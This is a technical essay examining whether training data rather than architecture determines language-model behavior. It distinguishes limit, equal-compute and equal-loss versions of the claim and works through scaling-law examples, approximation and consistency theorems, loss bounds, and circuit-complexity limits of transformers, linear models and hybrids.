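# The claim that data, not architecture, determines what AI models learn

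## The claim and its three versions

Anyone who trains a neural network chooses a design for it and data to train it on. Many researchers believe that the data determines what the trained model will do and that the design hardly matters. James Betker (2023) stated this belief in a much-quoted five-paragraph blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. Betker had spent almost a year at OpenAI training generative models, which produce text or images, and had noticed how similar the training runs looked. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", but based this on an impression from many runs and offered no measurements.

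When the programmer Simon Willison (2024) excerpted the post on his blog the following April, he cut the two sentences about image generators, which contain the post's only concrete comparisons. The omission matters because Betker treats at least three claims as one, and evidence for one of them often doesn't support the others.

### Basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its *architecture* is the set of operations it applies, along with their order and connections, all set before training. Engineers also choose the network's size, and can build the same kind of network with a hundred million weights or a hundred billion. A language model's *dataset* is a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the network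 gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text.

*Loss* measures how well the network does this on text held back from training. For a held-out text of $T$ tokens it is the average cross-entropy

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

in nats per token, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.30 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 10%, taking the geometric mean over the text. No model can bring the loss to zero, because nobody can fully predict text: several words could follow "her favorite color is". Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, use the standard way of splitting the loss in two:

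$$L = H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the text, the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *excess loss*. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones for that text, and it is zero only if the two match exactly.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on training. It grows with model size and the number of training tokens. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for loss as a function of model size, data or compute. Its coefficients set the height of the curve, and its exponents set how fast loss falls. A *compute multiplier*, which can be read from two such curves, is how many times more compute one design needs than another to reach the same loss or score.

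The last general concept, *inductive bias*, makes the debate possible. It is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 fit both the rule "double each time", which continues with 16, and the formula $n^2-n+2$, which continues with 14. A learner that answers 16 has an inductive bias toward doubling. Wilson and Frank, in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also start from the observation that finite data can fit more than one rule. They compared several kinds of network on sequence tasks and found that transformers favored a counting strategy and showed no preference for generalizing by hierarchical structure. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, use the term more broadly, for all "factors other than the data"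 that influence which solution a network finds.

On either definition, a finite dataset can't determine a model's behavior by itself, because something else has to determine whether the model gives 16 or 14. But the architectures people actually use could still all lead to nearly the same results in such cases. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that common language-model designs "might encode very similar inductive biases". This is the defensible core of Betker's view, and whether it is true is an empirical question.

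Most of the experiments compare three families of architecture. In a *transformer*, attention layers compare each token directly with earlier tokens, so the model can retrieve a name from thousands of words back. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the model must keep a record of every earlier token.

A *linear model*, such as Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, is a modern recurrent architecture that summarizes earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, which saves memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a context of 32,000 tokens, one standard attention layer stores 512 MiB, while one Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB. But the summary loses information, and *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies limited recall as the common weakness of linear models.

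A *hybrid* mixes attention layers with linear recurrent layers. According to Raschka's *hybrid attention*, the recurrent layers do most of the processing efficiently, and the few attention layers can still revisit individual tokens. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 69 linear recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). Outsiders don't know what the leading closed models use. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* includes a guess from March 2026 that the odds of a recurrent design among the three leading ones were "around a coin flip".

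### What Betker's sentences claim

Betker writes that "pretty much every model with enough weights and training time" ends up at the same point when trained on the same dataset. This is a claim about the limit of model size and training time. Betker doesn't specify how much is "enough", so no finite experiment can refute it. If two architectures still differ, a defender can reply that the models were too small or that training stopped too early. For the same reason, we can infer very little from the claim about any model that people have actually trained.

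Betker's next examples compare the outputs of finished models of finite size. Betker reports that "sufficiently large" diffusion models built from convolutional networks produce the same images as generators built from vision transformers, and that autoregressive sampling produces the same images as diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. An autoregressive model makes the picture piece by piece. Convolutional networks combine neighboring pixels, while vision transformers apply attention to patches of the image. These examples are close to the claim that equally good models behave alike whatever their design, which researchers can check for image generators by comparing the pictures. They don't match it exactly, because Betker doesn't mention loss, and the qualification "sufficiently large" brings the statement closer to a claim about the limit.

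Betker also writes that everything apart from the dataset is "a means to an end" in delivering compute efficiently to the job of approximating that dataset. This concedes that designs may differ in how much compute they need. Five months later, in *Compute Multipliers* (2023), Betker told anyone proposing to replace the transformer to show better test losses "with a fixed compute budget", and estimated that a 5% gain in efficiency could save a company with 4,000 GPUs about $5 million in hardware. Betker thus wrote "nothing else" while assuming that two designs can reach different losses with the same compute.

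### The versions stated precisely

| Version | Held fixed | Varies | Claimed to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit version | The source of the data | Architecture, while data, model size and training grow without bound | The function to which the models converge |
| Equal-compute version | The data and the training compute | Architecture | Loss |
| Equal-loss version | The data and the loss reached | Architecture, and with it the size and compute needed | Behavior |

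Let $f_A(N,D,S)$ be the function that a model of architecture $A$ computes when it has $N$ weights and has trained for $S$ steps on $D$ tokens. Under the *limit version*, $f_A$ and $f_B$ approach the same function as $N$, $D$ and $S$ all go to infinity. This version needs to specify the inputs on which the functions are compared, because more data can determine what a model does with the kinds of text in the data, but constrains much less what it does with *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are kinds of input that the training data rarely or never contains.

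In the *equal-compute version*, the claim is that $L_A(C)=L_B(C)$ for every $C$, where $L_A(C)$ is the lowest loss that architecture $A$ can reach with a budget of $C$ operations. Finding the lowest loss requires giving each architecture its own best settings and its own best split of the budget between model size and tokens. Otherwise, a difference in loss may only reflect more careful tuning. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, for instance, trained every design at its two or three best learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). The equality must hold for every $C$ because two loss curves can cross, so architectures that match at one budget may differ at others. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, asked whether ten designs improve at different rates as they grow.

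The *equal-loss version* is the claim that models A and B behave the same if $L_A=L_B$ after training on the same data, however much compute each took. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) made an early, related claim, that loss predicts performance on tasks regardless of model size and token count. Part of its evidence was a plot of four LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, in which most of the points fell on one curve. All four were transformers, though, so architecture hardly varied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues extended the idea across architectures, claiming that models with different setups but the same data and similar training losses "will exhibit closely matched downstream test performance".

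Loss is a single average, while behavior consists of many separate facts, so the equal-loss version isn't circular, though it can sound that way. Its strength depends on which of those facts "behavior" includes. The weakest form requires only equal average scores on standard benchmarks. A stronger form requires equal answers to individual questions, and a still stronger one requires equal responses to out-of-distribution inputs. Somebody who shows only the weakest form and then writes "the models behave the same" has claimed much more than the evidence supports.

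The equal-loss version is nearly a theorem when both models have zero excess loss, because both then give the true probabilities for the text in question, and therefore the same ones. But the models can still differ internally. Liu and colleagues built artificial languages whose true probabilities they could calculate, and trained models until the loss was almost as low as possible. Larger models, and models trained for longer after the loss stopped falling, still did better when the researchers adapted them to classification tasks. Their internal representations differed even though their predictions had become the same. These comparisons stayed within one family of architectures, so they don't test the equal-loss version as defined here, but they do show that models can differ in ways that loss doesn't measure.

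### How the versions come apart

Real language models are above the floor, where either the equal-compute or the equal-loss version can hold while the other fails. Two invented cases show how.

Suppose that architectures A and B reach the same loss at every budget, and that at $10^{21}$ operations both stand at 2.30. The equal-compute version holds. Now divide the held-out text into ordinary tokens, 98% of the total, and recall tokens, 2%, where the right answer is a name that appeared earlier. A has a loss of 2.33 on ordinary tokens and 0.83 on recall tokens. B has 2.30 on both. The averages agree:

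$$0.98\times 2.33+0.02\times 0.83=2.30=0.98\times 2.30+0.02\times 2.30.$$

But A typically gives the right name a probability of 44%, since $e^{-0.83}\approx 0.44$, and B gives it 10%. Anyone who asks the two models to look something up in a document will notice the difference at once. The equal-loss version of the claim fails because their average losses are equal only because B's tiny advantage on many tokens offsets its large weakness on a few.

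Something like this happens with real models. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a closely matched hybrid. The hybrid has the lower average loss, but the transformer is better at predicting tokens that close something opened earlier in the text. Allen-Zhu likewise reports that linear models that matched transformers on benchmark averages were unreliable at retrieving a fact from 500 tokens of context.

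In the other case, behavior depends on loss alone. Whenever A and B have the same loss, they give the same answers to every question, so the equal-loss version holds. Their scaling laws, with $C$ in units of $10^{21}$ operations, are

$$L_A(C)=1.80+0.50\,C^{-0.15},\qquad L_B(C)=1.80+0.59\,C^{-0.15}.$$

With $10^{21}$ operations, A reaches a loss of 2.30 and B reaches 2.39. B needs three times the compute to reach 2.30, because $0.59\times 3^{-0.15}\approx 0.50$. The compute multiplier is 3 at every budget, so the equal-compute version of the claim fails. The gap in loss is less than a tenth of a nat, so a chart of losses can make the architectures seem interchangeable even though B needs three times the compute to match A. Measured multipliers can be smaller and still matter. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid of Merrill and colleagues reached the loss of a comparable transformer on web text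 with 35% fewer operations, a multiplier of about 1.5.

Both curves in this example approach 1.80, so the limit version can be true of A and B even though B always needs three times as much compute to reach the same loss. The compute gap can also grow if the exponents differ. Suppose both designs have an excess loss of 0.50 at $10^{21}$ operations, but A's shrinks as $C^{-0.15}$ and B's as $C^{-0.12}$. A comparison at that budget would show a tie. At $10^{24}$ operations, A's excess loss is 0.18 and B's is 0.22, and B needs 5.6 times as much compute to match A. Their losses still converge in the limit. So neither a proof of the limit version nor a tie at one budget settles whether the equal-compute version is true.

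A developer with one dataset and one budget may wonder whether changing the architecture would change the product. If the equal-compute version is true, the change won't affect the loss. If the equal-loss version is also true, the same loss means the same behavior. The developer needs both to conclude that the product would stay the same. The new model might fail at lookups if only the equal-compute version is true, and it might reach a higher loss on the same budget if only the equal-loss version is. Even together, the two versions cover only what a model learns and what training costs. They leave out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is very different for a fixed-size state than for a growing record of every token.

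### "Determines", "matters more" and the meaning of "data"

Betker wrote that a model's behavior is "determined" by its dataset and "nothing else". Many people who repeat the claim mean something milder, that data matters more than architecture. The milder claim allows architecture to have large effects, and whether it is true depends on which datasets and architectures are compared. Replacing an English corpus with a Chinese one will change what the model writes far more than any change of architecture, but replacing one random half of a web crawl with the other half will make the data seem not to matter at all.

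Published rankings depend on this choice as well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the corpus, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the architecture, among other things, and found that the corpus had by far the largest influence on how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that architecture is "the dominant factor" for scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. But the statistical model behind that result compared architecture only with the training objective and one detail of the output layer, not with the choice of corpus, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The claim that most past progress in AI came from better data is also a "matters more" claim. It is about the changes that developers happened to make, so it could be true even if some untried architecture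 would make an enormous difference.

Some wordings fall between these versions. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) concludes that the internal vocabulary of both designs is "constrained by the statistical structure of the training data". Almost nobody would deny this, because a constraint may leave plenty of room for architecture to determine the rest.

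Like "determines", the word "data" is unclear. Betker's comparison of autoregressive sampling with diffusion changes more than the architecture, since one method trains a network to predict the next piece of an image and the other trains it to remove noise from the whole image. If their outputs are the same, then the training objective doesn't matter either, which is a stronger claim than one about architecture alone. Elsewhere, "data" implicitly includes the objective. Betker ends by saying that names such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to a dataset and not to the weights. But companies train such products further after the initial run on text, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is updated according to reward scores. If the scores count as data, then "dataset" means nearly everything except the architecture, and "determined by the dataset" loses most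 of its content.

The order of the examples can also count as part of the data. When adding a component to a design, Allen-Zhu kept the training tokens, their order, the tokenizer and the random seed the same within each model size and token budget. The comparison between transformers and linear models was less controlled. Both families saw the same number of tokens, but the smallest linear models read text in stretches of 16,384 tokens and the transformers in stretches of 4,096. The linear models also generally took two to three times as many training steps, with smaller batches. Whether the two families had "the same data" depends on whether the term covers how the text is divided into sequences and batches. Allen-Zhu argues that the differences favored the linear models, which would make their failures at retrieval stronger evidence of a weakness in the architecture.

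Two networks built with the same random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, can still start from different weights, which can distort a comparison between them. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed some attention terms from a network and tested whether this changed the benefit of one treatment of the data over another. Both versions used the same seed, but building the smaller network consumed random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights that the networks had in common started from different values. The estimated interaction between architecture and data was −0.69. When the researchers copied the starting weights across, it was +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The reduced architecture still performed worse overall after this correction.

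One remedy is to train each design several times with different seeds, and to count two architectures as behaving alike if they differ no more than two runs of the same architecture do. This is cheap at small scale, but Allen-Zhu puts the price of a single run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000, and therefore tried several learning rates instead of repeating seeds.

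## Theorems about unlimited data and model size

No finite experiment can refute the limit version, but mathematicians have studied such limits for decades. Universal approximation theorems describe which functions a kind of network could compute if it were large enough. Consistency theorems describe what a learner converges to as it receives more examples. Together they prove one reading of the limit version, but for reasons that have almost nothing to do with neural networks.

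### Universal approximation

George Cybenko (1989) and Kurt Hornik (1991) proved the classical results for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any margin of error, provided the layer has enough units and the weights are set suitably.

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved the counterpart for transformers. They represent a text of $n$ tokens as a table $X$ with $d$ numbers for each token. For every continuous function $f$ from such tables in a bounded region to tables of the same shape, and for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a transformer $g$ with

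$$\left(\int \lVert f(X)-g(X)\rVert_p^p\,dX\right)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

Each layer can be tiny, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, as long as the network has enough layers. The network also needs positional encodings, which are numbers added to each token to mark its place. Without them, it can compute only functions where shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way.

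The theorem fixes the length $n$ in advance. It also measures error as an average over the region, so $g$ may be badly wrong on a small part of it.

The proof cuts the region into small cubes of side $\delta$ and treats $f$ as constant on each cube. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, round the input to its cube. Attention layers then give each token a number unique to that token and its exact sequence, so the "I" in "I am happy" gets a different number from the "I" in "I am Bob". More feed-forward layers convert each number to the right output. The network is close to a lookup table with one entry per cube, and its depth grows in proportion to $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$. For ten tokens, one number per token and cubes of side 0.1, that is $10\times 10^{10}$, or about a hundred billion layers. Yun and colleagues showed that in the worst case no construction can avoid this exponential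 growth.

The proof uses attention only to produce the unique numbers. Yun and colleagues point out that any other component able to do so should preserve the result. This supports the limit version, since it means that very different designs can approximate the same functions. But universality doesn't show which design is better at any real size. Yun and colleagues found that replacing the first one or two attention layers of a 12-layer transformer with convolutions improved its results and that replacing more made them worse, neither of which the theorem predicts.

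### Consistency and the lookup table

Universal approximation guarantees only that good weights exist. A learner is *consistent* if its predictions converge to the best possible ones as the number of training examples grows, and *universally* consistent if this happens whatever the source of the examples.

Charles Stone proved in 1977 that nearest-neighbor methods can be universally consistent. Such a method stores every example and makes a prediction by averaging the answers of the $k$ stored examples most similar to the new input. The theorem requires independent examples from a single source, and $k$ must grow without bound while becoming a vanishing fraction of the stored examples. A growing $k$ averages out the noise in individual answers, and the vanishing fraction ensures that the neighbors get closer to the input. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the function to be learned,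 not even that it is continuous.

Proofs for neural networks need stronger assumptions. In *Transformers Are Universally Consistent*, Ghosh, Bose and Das (2025) prove their result for predicting numbers under squared error. They assume that the examples are independent, the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, and training finds the network with the lowest possible error on the examples. Language-model training differs because neighboring tokens depend on each other, the loss is cross-entropy, and training adjusts the weights step by step with no guarantee of reaching the best fit.

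If we grant consistency anyway, the limit version takes one line to prove. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the next token, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ be a distance averaged over inputs from the data source. Then

$$\lVert f_A-f_B\rVert\le\lVert f_A-q\rVert+\lVert q-f_B\rVert\to 0 .$$

Two learners that both approach $q$ must approach each other. This argument does not depend on either learner's architecture, so it also applies to impractical ones.

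For language, the simplest such learner is a table of counts. For each possible context of ten tokens, it records how often each token came next in the training text. With enough text, the recorded frequencies converge to the true probabilities given those ten tokens. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{10}$ contexts, or about $10^{47}$, and the 7-billion-parameter hybrid of Merrill and colleagues trained on about $6\times10^{12}$ tokens. Almost every row of the table would be empty. A transformer trained on the same text can handle a ten-token context it has never seen, because it generalizes from similar ones. In the limit this advantage disappears, since every context that can occur has occurred countless times, and the table predicts as well as the best transformer restricted to ten tokens of context. People who say that architecture doesn't matter presumably mean something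 stronger than this equivalence in the limit.

Stone's theorem gives no rate of convergence, and no single rate can hold for every possible source of data. Deriving a rate requires further assumptions, and the resulting rate can be extremely slow. Ghosh and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that falls as $t^{-1/(2d)}$, where $t$ is the number of input tokens and $d$ is the number of dimensions that represent each token. Halving this bound requires $2^{2d}$ times as much data. With ten dimensions, that is about a million times as much, and large language models use thousands of dimensions. Real models learn much faster than this, which is possible because the bound is only an upper limit on the error. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how fast they learn, which is the subject of the equal-compute version of the claim.

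A network can also represent functions that training doesn't find. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of trained models. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. They attribute this partly to the fact that theorists often show a task is easy by constructing suitable weights by hand, which doesn't guarantee that training can find them. For example, three of the seven theories class parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) as easy, but the small transformers couldn't fit even their training examples, a failure that more data wouldn't fix.

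If the limit version is right and architectures converge, their scaling laws should all have the same constant term, the loss that would remain with infinite size and data. Merrill and colleagues fitted this term separately for a transformer, a linear model and a hybrid, and found no statistically conclusive difference. This is weak support, because the estimates extrapolate to infinity from models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

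### How far two models with equal loss can differ

The equal-loss version is nearly a theorem at zero excess loss. How much of it survives when the excess loss is small but positive? For a context $c$, let $q$ be the true distribution of the next token and $p$ the model's. The expected loss after $c$ is

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)=-\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x)+\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so averaging over contexts gives $L=H+e$, where $e$ is the excess loss. Since $H$ is the same for every model, two models with equal loss on the same text have equal $e$. But their predictions needn't be close to each other, because $e$ measures only how far each model is from the true distribution.

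Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert p(x)-q(x)\rvert .$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of tokens. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)} .$$

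Now take models A and B, both with excess loss $e$, and write $D_A(c)$ and $D_B(c)$ for their divergences from the truth after context $c$. The distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to the truth plus the distance from the truth to B. Averaged over contexts, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{TV}(p_A,p_B)\le\mathbb{E}_c\sqrt{\tfrac12D_A(c)}+\mathbb{E}_c\sqrt{\tfrac12D_B(c)}\le 2\sqrt{\tfrac{e}{2}}=\sqrt{2e} .$$

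The last inequality holds because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

At $e=0.1$ the bound is $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$, and at $e=0.02$ it is $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$. So even two models within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible loss could differ, on an average token, by 20 percentage points in the probability they give to some set of continuations. At $e=0.5$ the bound reaches 1, the largest possible difference, so it no longer limits how much the models can differ. Real models may well have an excess loss this high. With the coefficients that Merrill and colleagues fitted for transformers, the excess loss of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about 0.64 nats.

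The bound is almost exact in simple cases. Suppose the true continuation of "her favorite color is" is "red" or "blue" with equal probability. Model A gives "red" 71% and "blue" 29%, and model B gives the reverse. Each has an excess loss of about 0.1, and the distance between them is 0.42. If both models always output their most probable token, A outputs "red" every time and B outputs "blue" every time. At an excess loss of 0.02, the split is about 60 to 40 and the distance is 0.2, but the two models still never output the same word.

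The guarantee weakens as the text gets longer, because the divergence adds up from token to token. For passages of $T$ tokens, the bound becomes $\sqrt{2Te}$. With $e=0.02$, it reaches 1 at 25 tokens, about the length of a long sentence. Beyond that, equal loss alone does not limit how different the two models' texts can be.

All of this concerns the worst case. Models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and if A and B both gave "red" a probability of 71%, the distance between them would be zero whatever their excess loss. The equal-loss version could therefore describe real models well. But equal losses wouldn't be enough to explain why. It would be true because the models had similar inductive biases, which only experiments can establish.

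### Rare skills

The earlier example with recall tokens showed how an average can hide a large difference on a few tokens. In general, if a skill matters on a fraction $r$ of tokens and lacking it costs $\Delta$ nats on each, the average loss rises by $r\Delta$. Take a skill that the model needs on one token in 2,000, and let its absence cost 2 nats there:

$$\frac{1}{2000}\times 2=0.001 .$$

A difference of two nats on a single token divides the probability of the right answer by $e^2\approx7.4$, for example from 90% to 12%. On a test made up only of such tokens, one model would nearly always succeed and the other would nearly always fail. But the second model can match the first model's average loss by giving every other correct token a probability 0.1% higher in relative terms, such as 10.01% instead of 10%.

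A model with an excess loss of 0.02 could completely fail to learn twenty skills like this one. A corpus of six trillion tokens contains three billion that require the skill, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from. But a researcher who compares only average losses would need to measure them to the third decimal place to notice whether the model had learned it.

A model with zero excess loss would have all these skills, because lacking any of them would add to its loss. But the rarer a skill is, the closer to zero the excess loss must be to guarantee that the model has it.

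### Inputs that the data never covers

Even in the limit, the theorems only cover inputs that the data source produces. A context with probability zero adds nothing to the loss, so a model can respond to it in any way without losing accuracy on the training distribution. The distance used to prove the limit version also ignores such contexts, because it averages over inputs from that source. Two architectures could converge on every text that people write and still react in opposite ways to a string of symbols that nobody has written. More data from the same source can't show which reaction is right, and the architecture and training procedure determine how each model reacts.

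Length is the most practical case. If all training sequences have at most 4,096 tokens, even infinitely many of them don't determine what the model should do at the 5,000th token. The theorem of Yun and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because its positional encodings are a table with exactly $n$ entries and none for position $n+1$. Other encodings extend to new positions, but in different ways. Altabaa and colleagues found that the choice of encoding strongly affects whether a transformer can handle sequences longer than those in training, and that different tasks need different encodings. Existing theory doesn't account for this. The encoding is part of the architecture, so two transformers that differ only in their encoding can give the same outputs at every length in the data but different outputs at longer lengths.

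### Functions that a fixed network can't compute

Universal approximation theorems let the network grow while the input length stays fixed. Expressivity theorems cover networks of fixed size on inputs of every length, and they show that what such a network can compute depends on its architecture.

Theorists usually answer by comparing networks with circuits of logic gates. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most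 two inputs and the depth grows at most logarithmically with the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰ (written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but nobody has proved it.

Transformers fall within TC⁰ because they have a fixed number of layers, and threshold circuits can compute the weighted averages in an attention layer at a fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites proofs of this for transformers with fixed numerical precision and for those whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. TC⁰ is only an upper bound, and Altabaa and colleagues note that fixed-precision transformers can't recognize some of the languages in it.

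*State tracking*, which means working out the result of a long series of changes, probably lies above the ceiling. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a shell game in which somebody swaps pairs among five objects many times and the player must say where one of them ended up. The same problem arises in a program that keeps exchanging the values of five variables. The order of the swaps matters, but one can still combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A series of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, so logarithmic depth is enough and the problem is in NC¹. It is also NC¹-complete, meaning that every other problem in NC¹ reduces to it. If a transformer of fixed depth could solve it at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

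This doesn't contradict universal approximation, because some transformer can handle 1,000 swaps and a deeper one can handle a million. The limit version still holds if the model can grow with the length of its inputs, but assuming the conjecture, it fails if one trained model has to be right at every length.

Linear models have different limits, and these depend on small details. Early designs such as Mamba are also confined to TC⁰. Gated DeltaNet updates its state by multiplying it with a matrix that depends on the current token. Merrill and colleagues show the effect of a factor of 2 in that matrix, using the vector $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

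$$I-kk^\top=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left replaces both values in a pair $(x,y)$ with their average, which loses the information about which was which. The matrix on the right swaps them, which it can do because it has a negative eigenvalue, meaning it reverses the sign of some vectors. With this change, Gated DeltaNet can express the shell game at any length. Merrill and colleagues made the change in their own hybrid and note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the layer without it.

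A linear model can't look up an arbitrary item in a long enough list. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. There are $2^m$ possible lists of $m$ bits, but a state of $s$ bits can take only $2^s$ values. If $s<m$, two different lists must lead to the same state. The model then gives the same answer for both, even when asked about a position where they differ. A transformer avoids this problem because its record of earlier tokens grows with the text.

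A hybrid can combine the two abilities. Merrill and colleagues define a task called state-based recall, in which a program has a long list of bits and five variables that point to positions in it. The program swaps the pointers many times, then reads the bit at one of them. They prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length by switching layer types only once, in either order. It can track the pointers and then look up the bit, or look up all five bits and then track those. A pure recurrent model can't store the list, and, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a pure transformer can't track the swaps. The small models they trained on these tasks largely behaved as the theorems predict.

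They also prove a more general result about models that receive extra blank tokens after the input, which give the network more room to compute without adding weights. Hybrids with this padding can solve every problem in NC¹. Earlier work had shown that transformers with padding, under an idealized form of attention, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

### How much the expressivity theorems depend on their assumptions

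The shell game is the hardest kind of state tracking, and ordinary text may mostly need easier kinds. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels according to what a program may do to its variables. Each model in the table can track the changes in its own row and every row above it, at any length.

| What the program does | Example | A model that can track it |
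|---|---|---|
| Sets a variable once | let x = 4 | Transformer with ordinary softmax attention and fixed precision |
| Overwrites it with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues |
| Changes it based on its old value | x = x + 5 | Transformer with idealized attention and precision that grows with length |
| Copies or swaps variables | x, y = y, x | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues |

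Transformers appear in two rows because the result depends on how the network stores its numbers. With fixed precision throughout, an ordinary transformer can handle only the first level. With more precision inside the attention sums, it can handle some of the second level but not all of it. Only the idealized version, in which a token attends equally to all of its best matches, is known to handle the third. Architecture, as defined here, doesn't include the number format, so part of the apparent effect of architecture in these theorems comes from numerical precision.

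A theorem's conclusion can fail when numbers are rounded. An earlier proof showed that no linear recurrent model without negative eigenvalues can tell whether a string contains an even number of a's, but it assumed exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues that can do this by using rounding errors.

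Another weak point is the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they turned out to be equal, padded transformers could track state after all, though the limit on recall in linear models would stand because it follows from counting. Confidence in such conjectures has fallen in 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in the field, from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on. He raised it to 96% in November, when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue. That proof doesn't settle the question about transformers because, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

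In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on hybrids without relying on the conjecture. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups in which each result determines where to look next. A transformer with $L+1$ attention layers can solve it, but a hybrid with $L-1$ attention layers can't, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each of them. For two lookups, three attention layers are enough, while one attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails. This is compatible with the advantage Merrill and colleagues found for hybrids, because recurrent layers add the ability to track state but are a poor replacement for attention when a task needs repeated lookups.

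But the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. It requires $Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the prompt. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp=2^{16}$. For two lookups the exponent is $1/1024$, so the prompt must have at least $2^{16384}$ tokens, or roughly $10^{4932}$. The proof therefore shows that the architectures differ in principle, but not whether they differ on a document of 100,000 tokens. Ye and colleagues say that the practical implications need testing.

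### Written reasoning

The limits on transformers apply to a single pass through the network, which produces one token. Someone who thinks architecture hardly matters can reply that models now write out their reasoning step by step, with another pass for each token. In the shell game, a model could write down the arrangement after every swap. A few layers can then work out each new arrangement from the last one and the next swap, and the number of steps grows with the length of the problem.

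Theorems support this reply. According to Ye and colleagues' survey of earlier work, a transformer of constant size that writes intermediate steps can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm, which covers every problem in NC¹. For the chain of lookups, a proof that doesn't rely on a conjecture shows that a small transformer with a single layer can solve it by writing out the steps, while a small transformer with $L$ layers can't solve it without them.

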